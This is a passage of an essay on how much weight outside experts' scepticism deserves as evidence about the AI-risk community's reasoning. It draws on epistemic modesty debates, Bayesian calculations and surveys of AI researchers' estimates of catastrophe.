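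Armstrong produced replacement figures for AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*. Of the predictions by people working on artificial general intelligence, 54 per cent put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers, 47 per cent for futurists and 13 per cent for everyone else. He warned that the data were very sparse, but they suggest that the groups differ and that the people trying to build general AI expected it soonest.

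The mistake affects only the comparison between experts and non-experts. The lack of feedback and the wide spread of dates remain, and Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, again judged expert predictions of AI timelines to be generally poor. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* rates these predictions as less reliable than many other kinds, but still potentially quite informative. The only substantial biases it lists as plausible are that optimistic people are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published, both of which favour early dates.

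This history supports the defenders' case less than they would like, because it concerns when human-level AI will arrive. A person can be very bad at predicting dates and still be right that a certain kind of system would be safe. The conditions that make experts unreliable also apply to the alignment community, whose members get no feedback on predictions of catastrophe either. Armstrong and Sotala, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, concluded that everyone should be much less certain about AI timelines.

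### Hype, burdens of proof and values

Krueger thinks many AI researchers dismissed the danger mainly for cultural and historical reasons. By 2012 the field had been through several cycles of hype that came to nothing. Most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and worked on narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. In his experience, the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

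Krueger spent ten years in the field and changed his mind, so he is a useful witness, but his essay is one man's account of other people's motives. The memory of failed hype also partly justifies doubt, as well as causing it. A researcher who has heard three times that thinking machines are imminent is right to want more evidence the fourth time. *Existential Risk I Don't Get It* applies similar reasoning to fears about AI, endorsing the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's point that new technologies predictably cause moral panics. People once feared that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. A long run of false alarms is some evidence against the next one, but it is weak evidence if the new technology differs from the earlier ones in a relevant way.

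Rob Bensinger has suggested four differences in mindset that might partly explain why the field does so little about a danger that many of its members think is real.

- **Caution in predicting and caution in deciding.** He borrows an example from Yudkowsky. When forecasting the revenue of a toll bridge, it is cautious to assume that half the expected traffic will turn up. When designing the bridge, it is cautious to assume ten times the expected traffic, much of it heavy trucks. A researcher who predicts modest effects from AI is being cautious in the first way and may be reckless in the second.
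- **Waiting for an alarm.** People hold back until some event makes it respectable to worry, and no such event may come in time.
- **Anchoring on the familiar.** They treat a machine cleverer than people as one more ordinary machine-learning system.
- **Thinking of extinction abstractly.** "The end of the world" belongs with myths and novels in people's minds, so it moves them less than the death of someone they know.

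The toll-bridge point and the point about alarms are better explanations of inaction than of disbelief. Two researchers could agree that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent but disagree about whether that calls for action now, and it would be wrong to count the one who does nothing as rejecting the argument. The other two points could explain real disbelief, but a sceptic can also apply them to people who worry about AI risk. Those who picture extinction vividly may overestimate its likelihood for that reason, and they may be too quick to assume that AI will be unlike earlier technology.

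Scepticism can still be useful evidence when the sceptic sets a high burden of proof. An engineer who wants experiments before she believes in a danger would presumably respond to them. Her doubt is evidence that the case for the danger falls short of a standard that serves her well elsewhere in her work. Defenders of the case can answer that the standard is unreasonable here, since nobody can safely run the decisive experiment, but they have to argue for that.

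Differences in values may explain some of the disagreement, but probably less than they seem to. Many in the alignment community are longtermists, who think that effects on people in the far future matter a great deal, and so see extinction as far worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Others care more about harms happening now. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) uses the historian David C. Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. But even without counting future generations, a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, so someone who finds the risk unimportant probably doubts the 1 per cent.

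### Money and careers

Russell suspected tribalism, with AI researchers uniting to defend their field against what they saw as an attack. He was struck that a report from AI100, a long-running project to assess the state of AI, gave no argument or evidence for its claim that superhuman robots are probably not even possible. Money is a more obvious motive, since researchers at AI companies earn their living from a technology that regulation might restrict.

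Interests can distort conclusions. Goldman cites research which found that 38 per cent of studies of new cancer drugs funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies.

But safety researchers have interests too. According to Schneier on Security, the wealthy technologist Jaan Tallinn co-founded the most prominent centres for studying AI safety. A researcher at such a centre who decided that the danger was small might lose her salary, and perhaps many friends and her sense of doing important work. Goldman also describes biases that affect a whole field, for example when researchers competing for funds habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders. Knowing about bias does not protect anyone from it either. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* reviews evidence that experts are prone to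 nearly the same cognitive biases as novices.

The incentives of people who run AI companies are even harder to interpret. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed the 2023 statement on extinction that Goudarzi reported. Signing may have gone against their commercial interest, but a warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful it is. An outsider can't easily tell whether they expected the warning to do their companies more harm or good. Incentives on both sides are a reason to give less weight to people's stated positions and more to their arguments.

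### Reading the literature first

Defenders of the AI risk argument often say that critics should read the literature before rejecting it. This is fair up to a point, since a critic who thinks the danger depends on machines hating us should first learn that it doesn't.

Taken further, the demand that critics master the literature before rejecting a view would protect any doctrine. Astrologers have a large technical literature, and most people who reject astrology couldn't cast a horoscope. They are still entitled to reject it, because they can see that its predictions don't come true and know of no way in which the planets could affect a marriage. If they had to master the literature first, few would finish, and nearly everyone left in the debate would be an astrologer. The demand is also usually made only of sceptics. A newcomer who accepts the AI risk argument after reading one persuasive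 essay is seldom told that she must master the objections first.

A better rule is that anyone who says a critic has missed something should be able to say briefly what it is. Russell's reply to the "switch it off" objection passes easily, because it has four short steps and a reader who has never heard of LessWrong can follow them and see which one she doubts. If the only reply is a reading list, the critic doesn't learn where she went wrong, and an observer has no reason to think she did.

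The rule also protects informed critics. Bareis and colleagues examined the literature on existential risk to identify its unstated assumptions, so explaining the off-switch problem to them would not answer their criticism.

### Explaining doubt and answering it

Suppose every explanation in this section is correct, and outside experts would have been sceptical almost regardless of how well the alignment community reasoned. In the invented example from the first section, the chance of scepticism was 90 per cent if the community reasoned badly. If the chance was 85 per cent even if the community reasoned well, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and the scepticism raises the probability of bad reasoning only from 50 per cent to about 51.

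These explanations can bring the likelihood ratio close to 1 but not below it, so they can't make scepticism count in the community's favour. Experts have laughed at a great many false ideas as well as some that turned out to be true, so the true ones don't show that scepticism is evidence for an idea, as some people imply.

An observer who accepts all of this should return to her view of the community's reasoning from before she heard about the sceptics. If she had already noticed that "goal-directed" means different things at different steps, or that supposedly independent routes to catastrophe share a premise, she has as much reason to worry about those faults as before. They still need to be fixed, even if Krueger's history of failed hype explains why engineers never looked for them.

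## The case for lowering confidence without condemning the reasoning

Someone who decides that outside scepticism is poor evidence about the alignment community's reasoning still has to decide how worried to be about AI. Advocates of epistemic modesty would have her move her estimate towards the sceptics', even if she can't see what is wrong with the AI risk argument. Careful people sometimes read the same evidence differently, and she can't assume that her own reading is correct.

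### Deferring when the experts disagree

Aryeh Englander takes roughly this position in his LessWrong post *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*. He gave a chance of between 5 and 95 per cent that, within 10 to 40 years, AI will match or exceed people at tasks such as long-term planning, scientific research and social manipulation. If that happens, he put the chance of permanent catastrophe at between 0.1 and 95 per cent. Multiplying these ranges gives an overall chance of between 1 in 20,000 and about 90 per cent.

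He did not trust his own reading of the arguments, for two reasons. People at least as clever as he was, who knew more and had thought about the subject longer, disagreed with him. His view also kept changing with whatever he was reading.

Englander found it hard to decide whom to trust instead. Safety researchers chose their field because they were worried, and working in it may have biased them further. Many in the wider group of AI researchers plainly haven't considered the arguments they attack. Englander therefore gives most weight to people who have relevant expertise and have clearly thought about the case against their own position. He gives them even more weight if they disagree with their close colleagues, so one more person at MIRI agreeing with Yudkowsky would hardly change his mind.

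He would also change his estimate if someone showed him that he had misunderstood the dispute, or gave him a good reason to trust one group over another on some part of it. He pays particular attention to concessions, and his upper limits are so high largely because many sceptics, as he reads them, accept much of what proponents claim. A direct argument would seldom persuade him unless it came with an explanation of why the experts on the other side hadn't already taken it into account.

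Ranges this wide are hard to act on because they include both negligible and near-certain danger. But Englander's method is more demanding than trusting whoever has the best credentials. It gives less weight both to an engineer who has never read the AI risk argument and to a forum member who learned her opinions from the forum.

### One judge among many

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) defends a much stronger policy. Lewis thinks people should almost always give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally good judge.

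Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They share all their arguments about a tree, and afterwards Adam is 80 per cent confident that it is an oak while Beatrice is only 40 per cent confident. Oliver knows nothing about trees but knows that Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable, so his best estimate is 60 per cent. Lewis thinks Adam should also say 60. If Adam moves his answer back towards 80 because the leaves look right to him, he counts the leaves twice, since they are already the reason for his original estimate.

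If people guess independently and their errors are random, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses, so the average of 100 guesses has about a tenth of the error of a single guess. Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that everyone makes, as a thousand engineers or a thousand forum readers might if they shared an assumption.

One worry is that nobody would discover anything if everybody deferred. Lewis answers that people should keep two estimates, one from their own reading of the arguments and one that also allows for everyone else's opinion. A researcher whose own reading gives a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe could keep arguing for 40 while basing her decisions on, say, 15.

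Publishing the 40 also helps other people, because they can then combine it with their own readings without counting anyone twice. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* described unpublished simulations in which people guessed a cow's weight one after another, each mixing their own observation with the average so far. The more weight people gave to the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight.

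Lewis also says that people who believe they have found an argument the experts have missed should show it to the experts. If it is as powerful as they think, it should change some minds, and if it changes few, they should think less of it. This is a sensible test for the AI risk argument, but only with experts who have read it.

Modesty involves some criticism of how people reason. Lewis thought that rationalists and effective altruists were too confident when they disagreed with outside experts, and too deferential towards a few admired thinkers of their own. Ignoring informed disagreement is a mistake in reasoning, but a person can make it even when she understands the arguments well, and she can correct it by lowering her confidence without withdrawing any argument.

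### Why disagreement needs an explanation

The theoretical case for modesty usually starts with a short proof from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It shows that two people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things can't end up with different probabilities for an event if those final probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge is a strong condition, because each person must know the other's probability, know that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

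The proof has four steps:

1. Let P be the set of possibilities that the two people commonly know they are in.
2. Divide P according to what the first person might have learned. Her probability for the event must be the same number, q1, in every part, because otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge.
3. The probability of the event given P is an average over these parts, so it is also q1.
4. The same reasoning about the second person shows that the probability given P is q2. It can have only one value, so q1 = q2.

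Knowing each other's probabilities isn't enough to make two people agree. Aumann gives an abstract counterexample, which is easier to follow with cups. A ball is equally likely to be under any of four cups, and Mary and John each estimate the probability that it is under either cup 1 or cup 4. Both know that Mary will learn whether it is under one of cups 1 and 2 or one of cups 3 and 4, and that John will learn only whether it is under cup 4. Suppose the ball is under cup 1. Mary learns that it is under 1 or 2, so her probability is one half. John learns only that it isn't under 4, so his is one third. Each can work out the other's probability, but they still disagree.

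If they announce their figures in turn, they soon agree. When John announces one third, it becomes public knowledge that the ball isn't under cup 4. Mary then repeats her answer of one half. If the ball had been under cup 3, she would have said zero, so John rules out cup 3 and moves to one half as well.

Economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion a "powerful summary" of everything that person knows, and add that Aumann's result needs many strong assumptions. Another of Aumann's examples shows how much a summary can leave out. Two people who know nothing about a coin's bias each toss it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds, while the other gets tails and puts it at one third. After comparing figures, they settle on one half.

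Now suppose each of them tosses the coin four times, and one gets three heads while the other gets only one. Their figures are again two thirds and one third. But if neither knows how many tosses the other had, each may suspect that the other has seen fewer and give more weight to their own results. Similarly, when an engineer says the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 per cent, we can't tell from her figure whether she spent five minutes on the question or five years.

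People also start from different probabilities. Aumann cites John Harsanyi's argument that rational people with the same information would have no basis for differing, but he notes that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree "heartily". He doesn't regard this as conclusive evidence against Harsanyi, because such people may suspect each other of systematic bias. In disputes about AI, some people begin with a strong presumption that new technologies turn out fine, and each side has theories about the other's motives. So the theorem doesn't require an alignment researcher to adopt an engineer's estimate. But it does imply that if two people have thoroughly compared views and still disagree, they started from different probabilities, distrust each other's reasoning or have made a mistake.

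### How much weight to give a peer

Philosophers have tried to say what people should do when Aumann's conditions don't hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the field "a mere infant". *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (Jehle and Fitelson 2009) quotes a standard example from David Christensen. Five people at a restaurant agree to add a 20 per cent tip and split the bill evenly. If two diners who are equally good at mental arithmetic get slightly different answers, it seems obvious that each should become less sure.

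Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that we should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as our own. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and believe at the outset that they are equally good at it. If one of them could reasonably be 70 per cent confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after enough disagreements she would conclude that she had the better record, and was therefore the better judge, without ever having checked the result of a race. This is absurd, so it wasn't reasonable for her to be 70 per cent confident.

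Elga defines a peer as someone you would expect, before thinking the question through, to be as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed. That expectation can depend on the circumstances. If your friend can't think in hot weather and the day is hot, you may favour your own answer. You may also favour it if you work out that each diner owes $28 and your friend says $280, because you would have expected beforehand that an answer you found ridiculous would probably be wrong.

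Christensen thinks that in a disagreement we must judge the other person independently of the reasoning in dispute. *Disagreement as evidence* (Christensen 2009) discusses this principle, which divides philosophers. An alignment researcher who follows it can discount an engineer for not having read the AI risk argument, since she can check that without assuming the argument is right, but not just for rejecting it.

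The rule is harder to follow when people disagree about many connected questions. Elga's example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of these, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion and doesn't regard her as a peer. If Ann tried to set aside every connected opinion, she would have no basis for judging Beth's reliability. Elga concludes that giving peers equal weight doesn't require people to suspend judgment on everything controversial.

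This seems to make it too easy for people to avoid changing their minds. An alignment researcher and a sceptical engineer may disagree about whether training produces goals, how fast AI will improve and whether abstract arguments are worth much. Each could conclude from those disagreements that the other isn't a peer. Elga does say that we should listen to opposing arguments, and that people with much in common should often move towards each other. But for modesty to have much effect on the AI dispute, the two sides need a way to judge each other that doesn't depend on the dispute, such as a record of predictions about AI.

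### The arguments still count

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view. He imagines two people who study the same evidence about a hypothesis. One becomes 80 per cent confident that it is true, and the other 20 per cent. The evidence supports 20 per cent, and the second person gave that answer because she understood the evidence. If they split the difference, both end up at 50 per cent. Kelly finds it implausible that she should move as far as someone who misread the evidence.

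In another of his examples, the evidence supports 30 per cent confidence, but two people misjudge it and arrive at 70 and 90. They meet and average their figures to 80. On the equal weight view, 80 is now the reasonable figure for both, although neither had a good reason for a high figure before they met. This could happen on a forum where overconfident members reassure one another, or in an engineering department whose members have all dismissed a danger too quickly.

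Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, is that people should weigh both the original evidence and what others concluded from it. He still finds it plausible that even a person who read the evidence correctly should move somewhat towards a peer who disagrees, and that most people are too confident about controversial subjects. So Kelly and Elga could both advise a confident alignment researcher to lower her estimate, though perhaps by different amounts.

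Kelly's advice is hard to follow because both sides of a dispute usually believe they read the evidence correctly. An alignment researcher who did read it correctly may be right to stay closer to her original view, but an observer who can't judge the arguments can't tell whether she did. The equal weight view is more useful to that observer, who can apply it without first settling the dispute.

Kelly (2006) counts people as peers only if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments, and equally intelligent and careful. Few alignment researchers and outside engineers would be each other's peers by that standard, since each group usually knows things the other doesn't.

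The equal weight view is itself contested among philosophers, as Brian Weatherson points out, so people who hold it seem obliged to become less sure of it. Lewis admits that most of the experts he might consult don't accept a view as strong as his. He proposes to be modest about everything except the rules for being modest, and concedes that this is inelegant.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacks "modest epistemology" in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He argues that groups of experts sometimes fail for reasons an outsider can identify, such as bad incentives, and that an outsider who identifies them may trust her own judgment over the experts'. When Lewis posted his essay on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus, a commenter hoped readers wouldn't think Yudkowsky was attacking only the essay's strong version of modesty.

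Yudkowsky points out that Aumann's ideal reasoners never defer for the sake of agreeing. They agree because each follows the evidence, which includes what the other believes. He accuses modest people of judging their own reliability by that of the average person who thinks they reason well, and throwing away any more specific evidence they have about themselves. By the same method, he says, you should now believe there is about a 33 per cent chance that you are asleep, because dreaming people also tend to think they are awake.

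This is a good objection to ignoring what you know about yourself, but a modest person doesn't have to do that. Lewis gives more weight to better judges and would let anyone with a real advantage count it, but he wants to know what the advantage is. A doctor who disagrees with a patient about a rash can point to her training and her past cases. Someone might say he reasons better than most machine-learning researchers because he has studied cognitive biases, but that study may or may not have made his beliefs more accurate.

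Yudkowsky also asks why modest people don't believe in God, since most of humanity does. If they can overrule the majority on that question, he sees no reason why he shouldn't overrule physicists on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Lewis replies that the number of believers matters less than it seems, because most didn't reach their belief independently, and that the best-informed people are more often atheists. He still put the probability of God's existence at about 10 per cent, mainly because some very good thinkers believe. Lewis deserves credit for accepting an awkward result, but his answer relies on several judgments about who is well informed, and he concedes that such judgments can start to look like judgments about the question itself.

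Lewis's example of the problem of choosing which experts to defer to is close to the dispute about AI. In the early 1940s, experts on explosives would probably have said that a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones was impossible. The physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. Someone who wanted to defer to the experts first had to notice that the question was about physics. Lewis suggests looking at which group changes its mind when the two talk.

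Yudkowsky's remaining objection is practical. He says he would take modesty much more seriously if he saw modest people outperforming everyone else. Lewis answers that people remember the mavericks who were right and forget the larger number who were wrong. He thinks even the best contrarians are right less than half the time, though more often than chance would predict. Neither man offers a systematic count, so this part of their dispute is still open.

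They are closer in practice than this suggests. Yudkowsky spent about two months writing a script for a class on sunk costs, against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to improvise a session and see what happened. The script failed. He had understood her reasons but still thought he was more likely to be right. Afterwards he became reluctant to disagree with her. So he does defer to people, but only after experience shows him he should. He also knows that his approach is easy to abuse. In *Living in an inadequate world*, another chapter of the book, he warns the sloppy thinker: "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it".

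### Averaging two estimates

The simplest way to act on modesty is to take an average. Suppose an alignment researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and an equally well-informed outside expert puts it at 10 per cent. (In a survey from December 2024 that the commentator Richard Hanania cites, these were the upper quartile and the median.) One common method is to take the geometric mean of their odds:

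1. A probability of 25 per cent is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.333. A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111.
2. Multiply the odds together and take the square root, which gives 0.192.
3. Convert this back to a probability by dividing 0.192 by 1.192. The result is about 16 per cent.

The ordinary average is 17.5 per cent, so the choice of method makes little difference here. It matters more when one estimate is very small. For estimates of 50 per cent and 1 per cent, the ordinary average is 25.5 per cent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 per cent. The odds method also fits well with likelihood ratios, because if both people learn something that doubles their odds, their pooled odds double too, whether they update before or after pooling.

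The combined estimate also depends on how many people are included and how much weight each gets. If nine equally informed outside experts say 10 per cent and one alignment researcher says 25, weighting all ten equally gives about 11 per cent. If there is only one outside expert, and the researcher deserves twice the weight because she has studied the question for longer, the result is about 19 per cent.

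Averaging can also go badly wrong. Lewis borrows an example from Hal Finney in which two people each see a different one of two tossed coins, and both coins have landed heads. Each person says the chance that both are heads is one half. The average is also one half, but once both have answered, the correct answer is 1, because either of them would have said zero after seeing tails. When people have different evidence, they should work out what each opinion reveals, and use the average only as a rough substitute when they can't.

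Lowering the estimate from 25 to 16 per cent may not change what anyone should do. A reader of Hanania's article argued that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of human extinction call for very similar policies. The average also estimates only the danger and doesn't measure how well anyone reasoned about it.

### What one sceptic is worth

How much we can learn about the reasoning from expert scepticism depends partly on how many experts have read the AI risk argument. Suppose a share *e* of outside experts have engaged with it. Suppose also that an engaged expert has a 60 per cent chance of being persuaded if the reasoning is sound and a 20 per cent chance if it is unsound, and that nobody who hasn't engaged is persuaded. These numbers are illustrative, and no survey has measured them.

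The chance that a randomly chosen expert is unpersuaded is then 1 − 0.6*e* if the reasoning is sound and 1 − 0.2*e* if it is unsound. So one unpersuaded expert gives a likelihood ratio in favour of "unsound" of

(1 − 0.2*e*) / (1 − 0.6*e*).

The observer applies this ratio once for each expert who reached a view independently, so ten who copied one source count only once.

| Share who have engaged | One sceptic | Ten independent sceptics | Ten who copied one source |
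|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.04 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 1.29 | 12 | 1.29 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 324 | 1.78 |

An observer might start out thinking the reasoning is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If only a tenth of experts have engaged with it, ten independent sceptics raise her probability that it is unsound from 50 to about 60 per cent. If nine tenths have engaged, the same ten raise it to 99.7 per cent. People who think outside scepticism exposes weak reasoning are in effect assuming that most experts have engaged, while people who think it shows little are assuming that few have.

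Many observers don't know which row is right. Suppose one of them thinks that *e* is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent. Her answer is then about 1.8, far closer to 1.5 than to 324. If nearly all the experts had engaged, even unsound reasoning would probably have persuaded at least one of the ten. Finding none suggests that few have engaged, in which case their scepticism is weak evidence. Her probability that the reasoning is unsound rises from 50 to 64 per cent, which is enough to lower her confidence in it but not to condemn anyone.

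It helps to know which experts have engaged with the argument. An unpersuaded expert who is known to have engaged with it gives a likelihood ratio of 2. One who is known not to have engaged gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence, and adding more such experts doesn't change that.

The number of persuaded experts also matters a great deal. In this model, each persuaded expert gives a ratio of 3 in favour of sound reasoning. If a tenth of experts have engaged with the argument and one out of ten independent experts is persuaded, the ten responses together favour sound reasoning by about 2 to 1. If nine tenths have engaged, the same result favours unsound reasoning by about 60 to 1, and four of the ten would have to be persuaded to tip the balance towards sound reasoning. In reality, some people accept the AI risk argument without having engaged with it, so a convert is worth less than 3 unless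 the observer knows that she has read the argument.

All of this depends on experts being fairly good at telling sound reasoning from unsound. Suppose sound reasoning has a 45 per cent chance of persuading an engaged expert and unsound reasoning has a 35 per cent chance. Even if nine tenths of experts have engaged, ten independent sceptics give a likelihood ratio of only about 4 in favour of the reasoning being unsound. If the two chances are equal, the sceptics give no evidence about the reasoning, however many there are and however much they have read.

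An observer who becomes more doubtful about the alignment community's reasoning should also worry somewhat less about AI. Suppose she would put the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent if the reasoning were sound, and at 5 per cent, her estimate before she heard the argument, if it were unsound. If she thinks the reasoning is equally likely to be sound or unsound, her overall estimate is 15 per cent. If she raises the chance that it is unsound to 64 per cent, her estimate falls to about 12 per cent. It should fall further if the sceptics know something about the technology that makes catastrophe less likely. That would be evidence about the danger itself, even if the community had reasoned well from everything it knew.

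## How sceptical outside experts are, and of what

Most AI researchers who have answered surveys on the subject think an AI catastrophe is improbable, but many of them give it a chance of one in ten or more. Most therefore don't fit well into either of the groups used in the last calculation, the persuaded and the unpersuaded.

### What AI researchers answer

The best evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led four times since 2016. For the fourth round, in December 2024, her team emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI venues. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, about 10 per cent. The team removed those it had invited by mistake, analysed 1,580 responses, and published the results in September 2026.

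Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10 per cent and their mean was 18.3 per cent. Other respondents, chosen at random, saw one of two variants of the question. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of the 1,489 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

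The median for the same question in 2023 was 5 per cent, but its doubling in about a year overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few respondents change their answers. The mean, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives as 16.2 per cent for the earlier survey, rose much less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) also reported that in 2023 between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, already gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

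Many researchers are also optimistic about AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported that 296 machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 seemed optimistic about AI's effect on humanity. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. A person can expect AI to go well and still think it has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

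A survey from October 2026 by the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5 per cent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Yet 30.4 per cent thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 per cent thought it somewhat plausible. With so few respondents, these percentages could easily be off by several points. "Major risk" is also a much looser phrase than "extinction".

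### Whether the sample is skewed

Nine out of ten researchers Grace's team contacted in 2024 did not reply. If researchers who find the subject silly were more likely to ignore the invitation, the published estimates of AI risk are too high.

Grace answers this and other objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with data from the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15 per cent. She cites an analysis suggesting that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get a response rate of about 10 per cent. The 2023 rate is normal by that standard, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

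Her other answers are better. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most recipients had little reason to accept or decline because of their views on extinction. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left because of the extinction questions. She also looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey in order to raise the alarm about the subject, yet their median was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample.

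So a disproportionate response from worried researchers does not explain the 5 per cent median. It is harder to show that the people who didn't respond would have given similar answers. In 2024 Grace included a link that let people say why they were declining, but only twelve used it, far too few to generalise from. Two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

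Suppose this bias made researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more twice as likely to respond as everyone else. If their true share of the profession is *s*, their share of the respondents is 2*s* / (1 + *s*). For that to equal the observed 51 per cent, *s* must be about 34 per cent. Even if they were three times as likely to respond, about 26 per cent of the researchers who publish at these venues would give at least a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

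The response biases that Grace could measure were small or would have lowered the estimates of risk. Women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but only about a tenth of the researchers contacted were women. People who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia also responded less often, and those who did respond gave higher estimates of the risk. The 2024 survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues the team used to compile its list. Nobody knows whether including more of them would raise or lower the figures.

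Critics have also suspected that the survey's funders want alarming results. Grace replies that money for such work is easy to find, and that she spends much of it paying respondents, which would be a strange way to create a bias. In 2022 she sent some invitations with no logo and others with various logos, including those of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Response rates hardly differed, although she concedes that this wasn't a careful experiment. Her reply addresses who answers, but a funder's interests could also affect which questions a survey asks.

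### What a respondent means by 10 per cent

Grace's question covers both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a respondent who gives 10 per cent may think extinction very unlikely. Grace concedes that the survey can't separate the two. She suspects that extinction accounts for a small part of the total, partly because some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. The figures are therefore a better guide to opinion about the AI risk argument, which also covers permanent loss of control, than to how many researchers expect everyone to die.

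The wording of the question also affected the answers. One variant asked only about catastrophes caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Its median in 2023 was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the general question, although these catastrophes are a subset of those caused by AI and so can't be more probable. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps mentioning a specific cause made disaster easier to imagine. Forecasts of when AI will arrive are even more sensitive to wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a case in which two similar questions gave median dates more than 69 years apart.

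More worryingly, people may say 5 per cent when they mean something far smaller. Karger and colleagues (2023) told some respondents the odds of a few rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". These people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way, a drop that would turn 5 per cent into roughly 1 in 20 million.

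Grace has two good replies. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave answers well above 5 per cent, which are hard to explain as attempts to express tiny fractions. She adds that, as far as she knows, only one study has found the effect. But examples such as lightning may have pushed people towards very small numbers, and a percentage scale may push them towards larger ones. It would be unwise to make much of the difference between 5 and 10 per cent. The surveys are better evidence that most of these researchers don't think the danger is negligible, though that depends on Karger's effect being rare.

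### How far apart insiders and outsiders are

At a summit on existential risk in February 2026, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a similar question about extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Of those who answered, 59 allowed the organisers to publish their answers.

| Who answered | When | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
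| AI researchers | December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Safety leaders at the summit | February 2026 | 25% | 34.1% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | 2025–26 | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The two professional groups overlap a good deal. About a quarter of the AI researchers gave 25 per cent or more, so they are at least as worried as the median safety leader. About a quarter of the safety leaders gave 14 per cent or less, which is close to the median AI researcher's answer. The disagreement within each group is larger than the gap between the two medians. The safety leaders' answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent.

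The comparison is rough because more than a year separates the two surveys and only the summit's question had a deadline. Some of the AI researchers also belong to the alignment community, though probably no more than a tenth, since only 10.3 per cent of respondents in 2023 said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. The organisers also chose whom to invite to the summit, and one critic complained that they had favoured people with similar views, so the range of opinion in the alignment community may be wider still.

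The audience at Harvard was more worried than the safety leaders. Its members had chosen to attend an event about AI and existential risk, which probably explains much of the difference. The question they answered also added a condition about AI development going "unimpeded".

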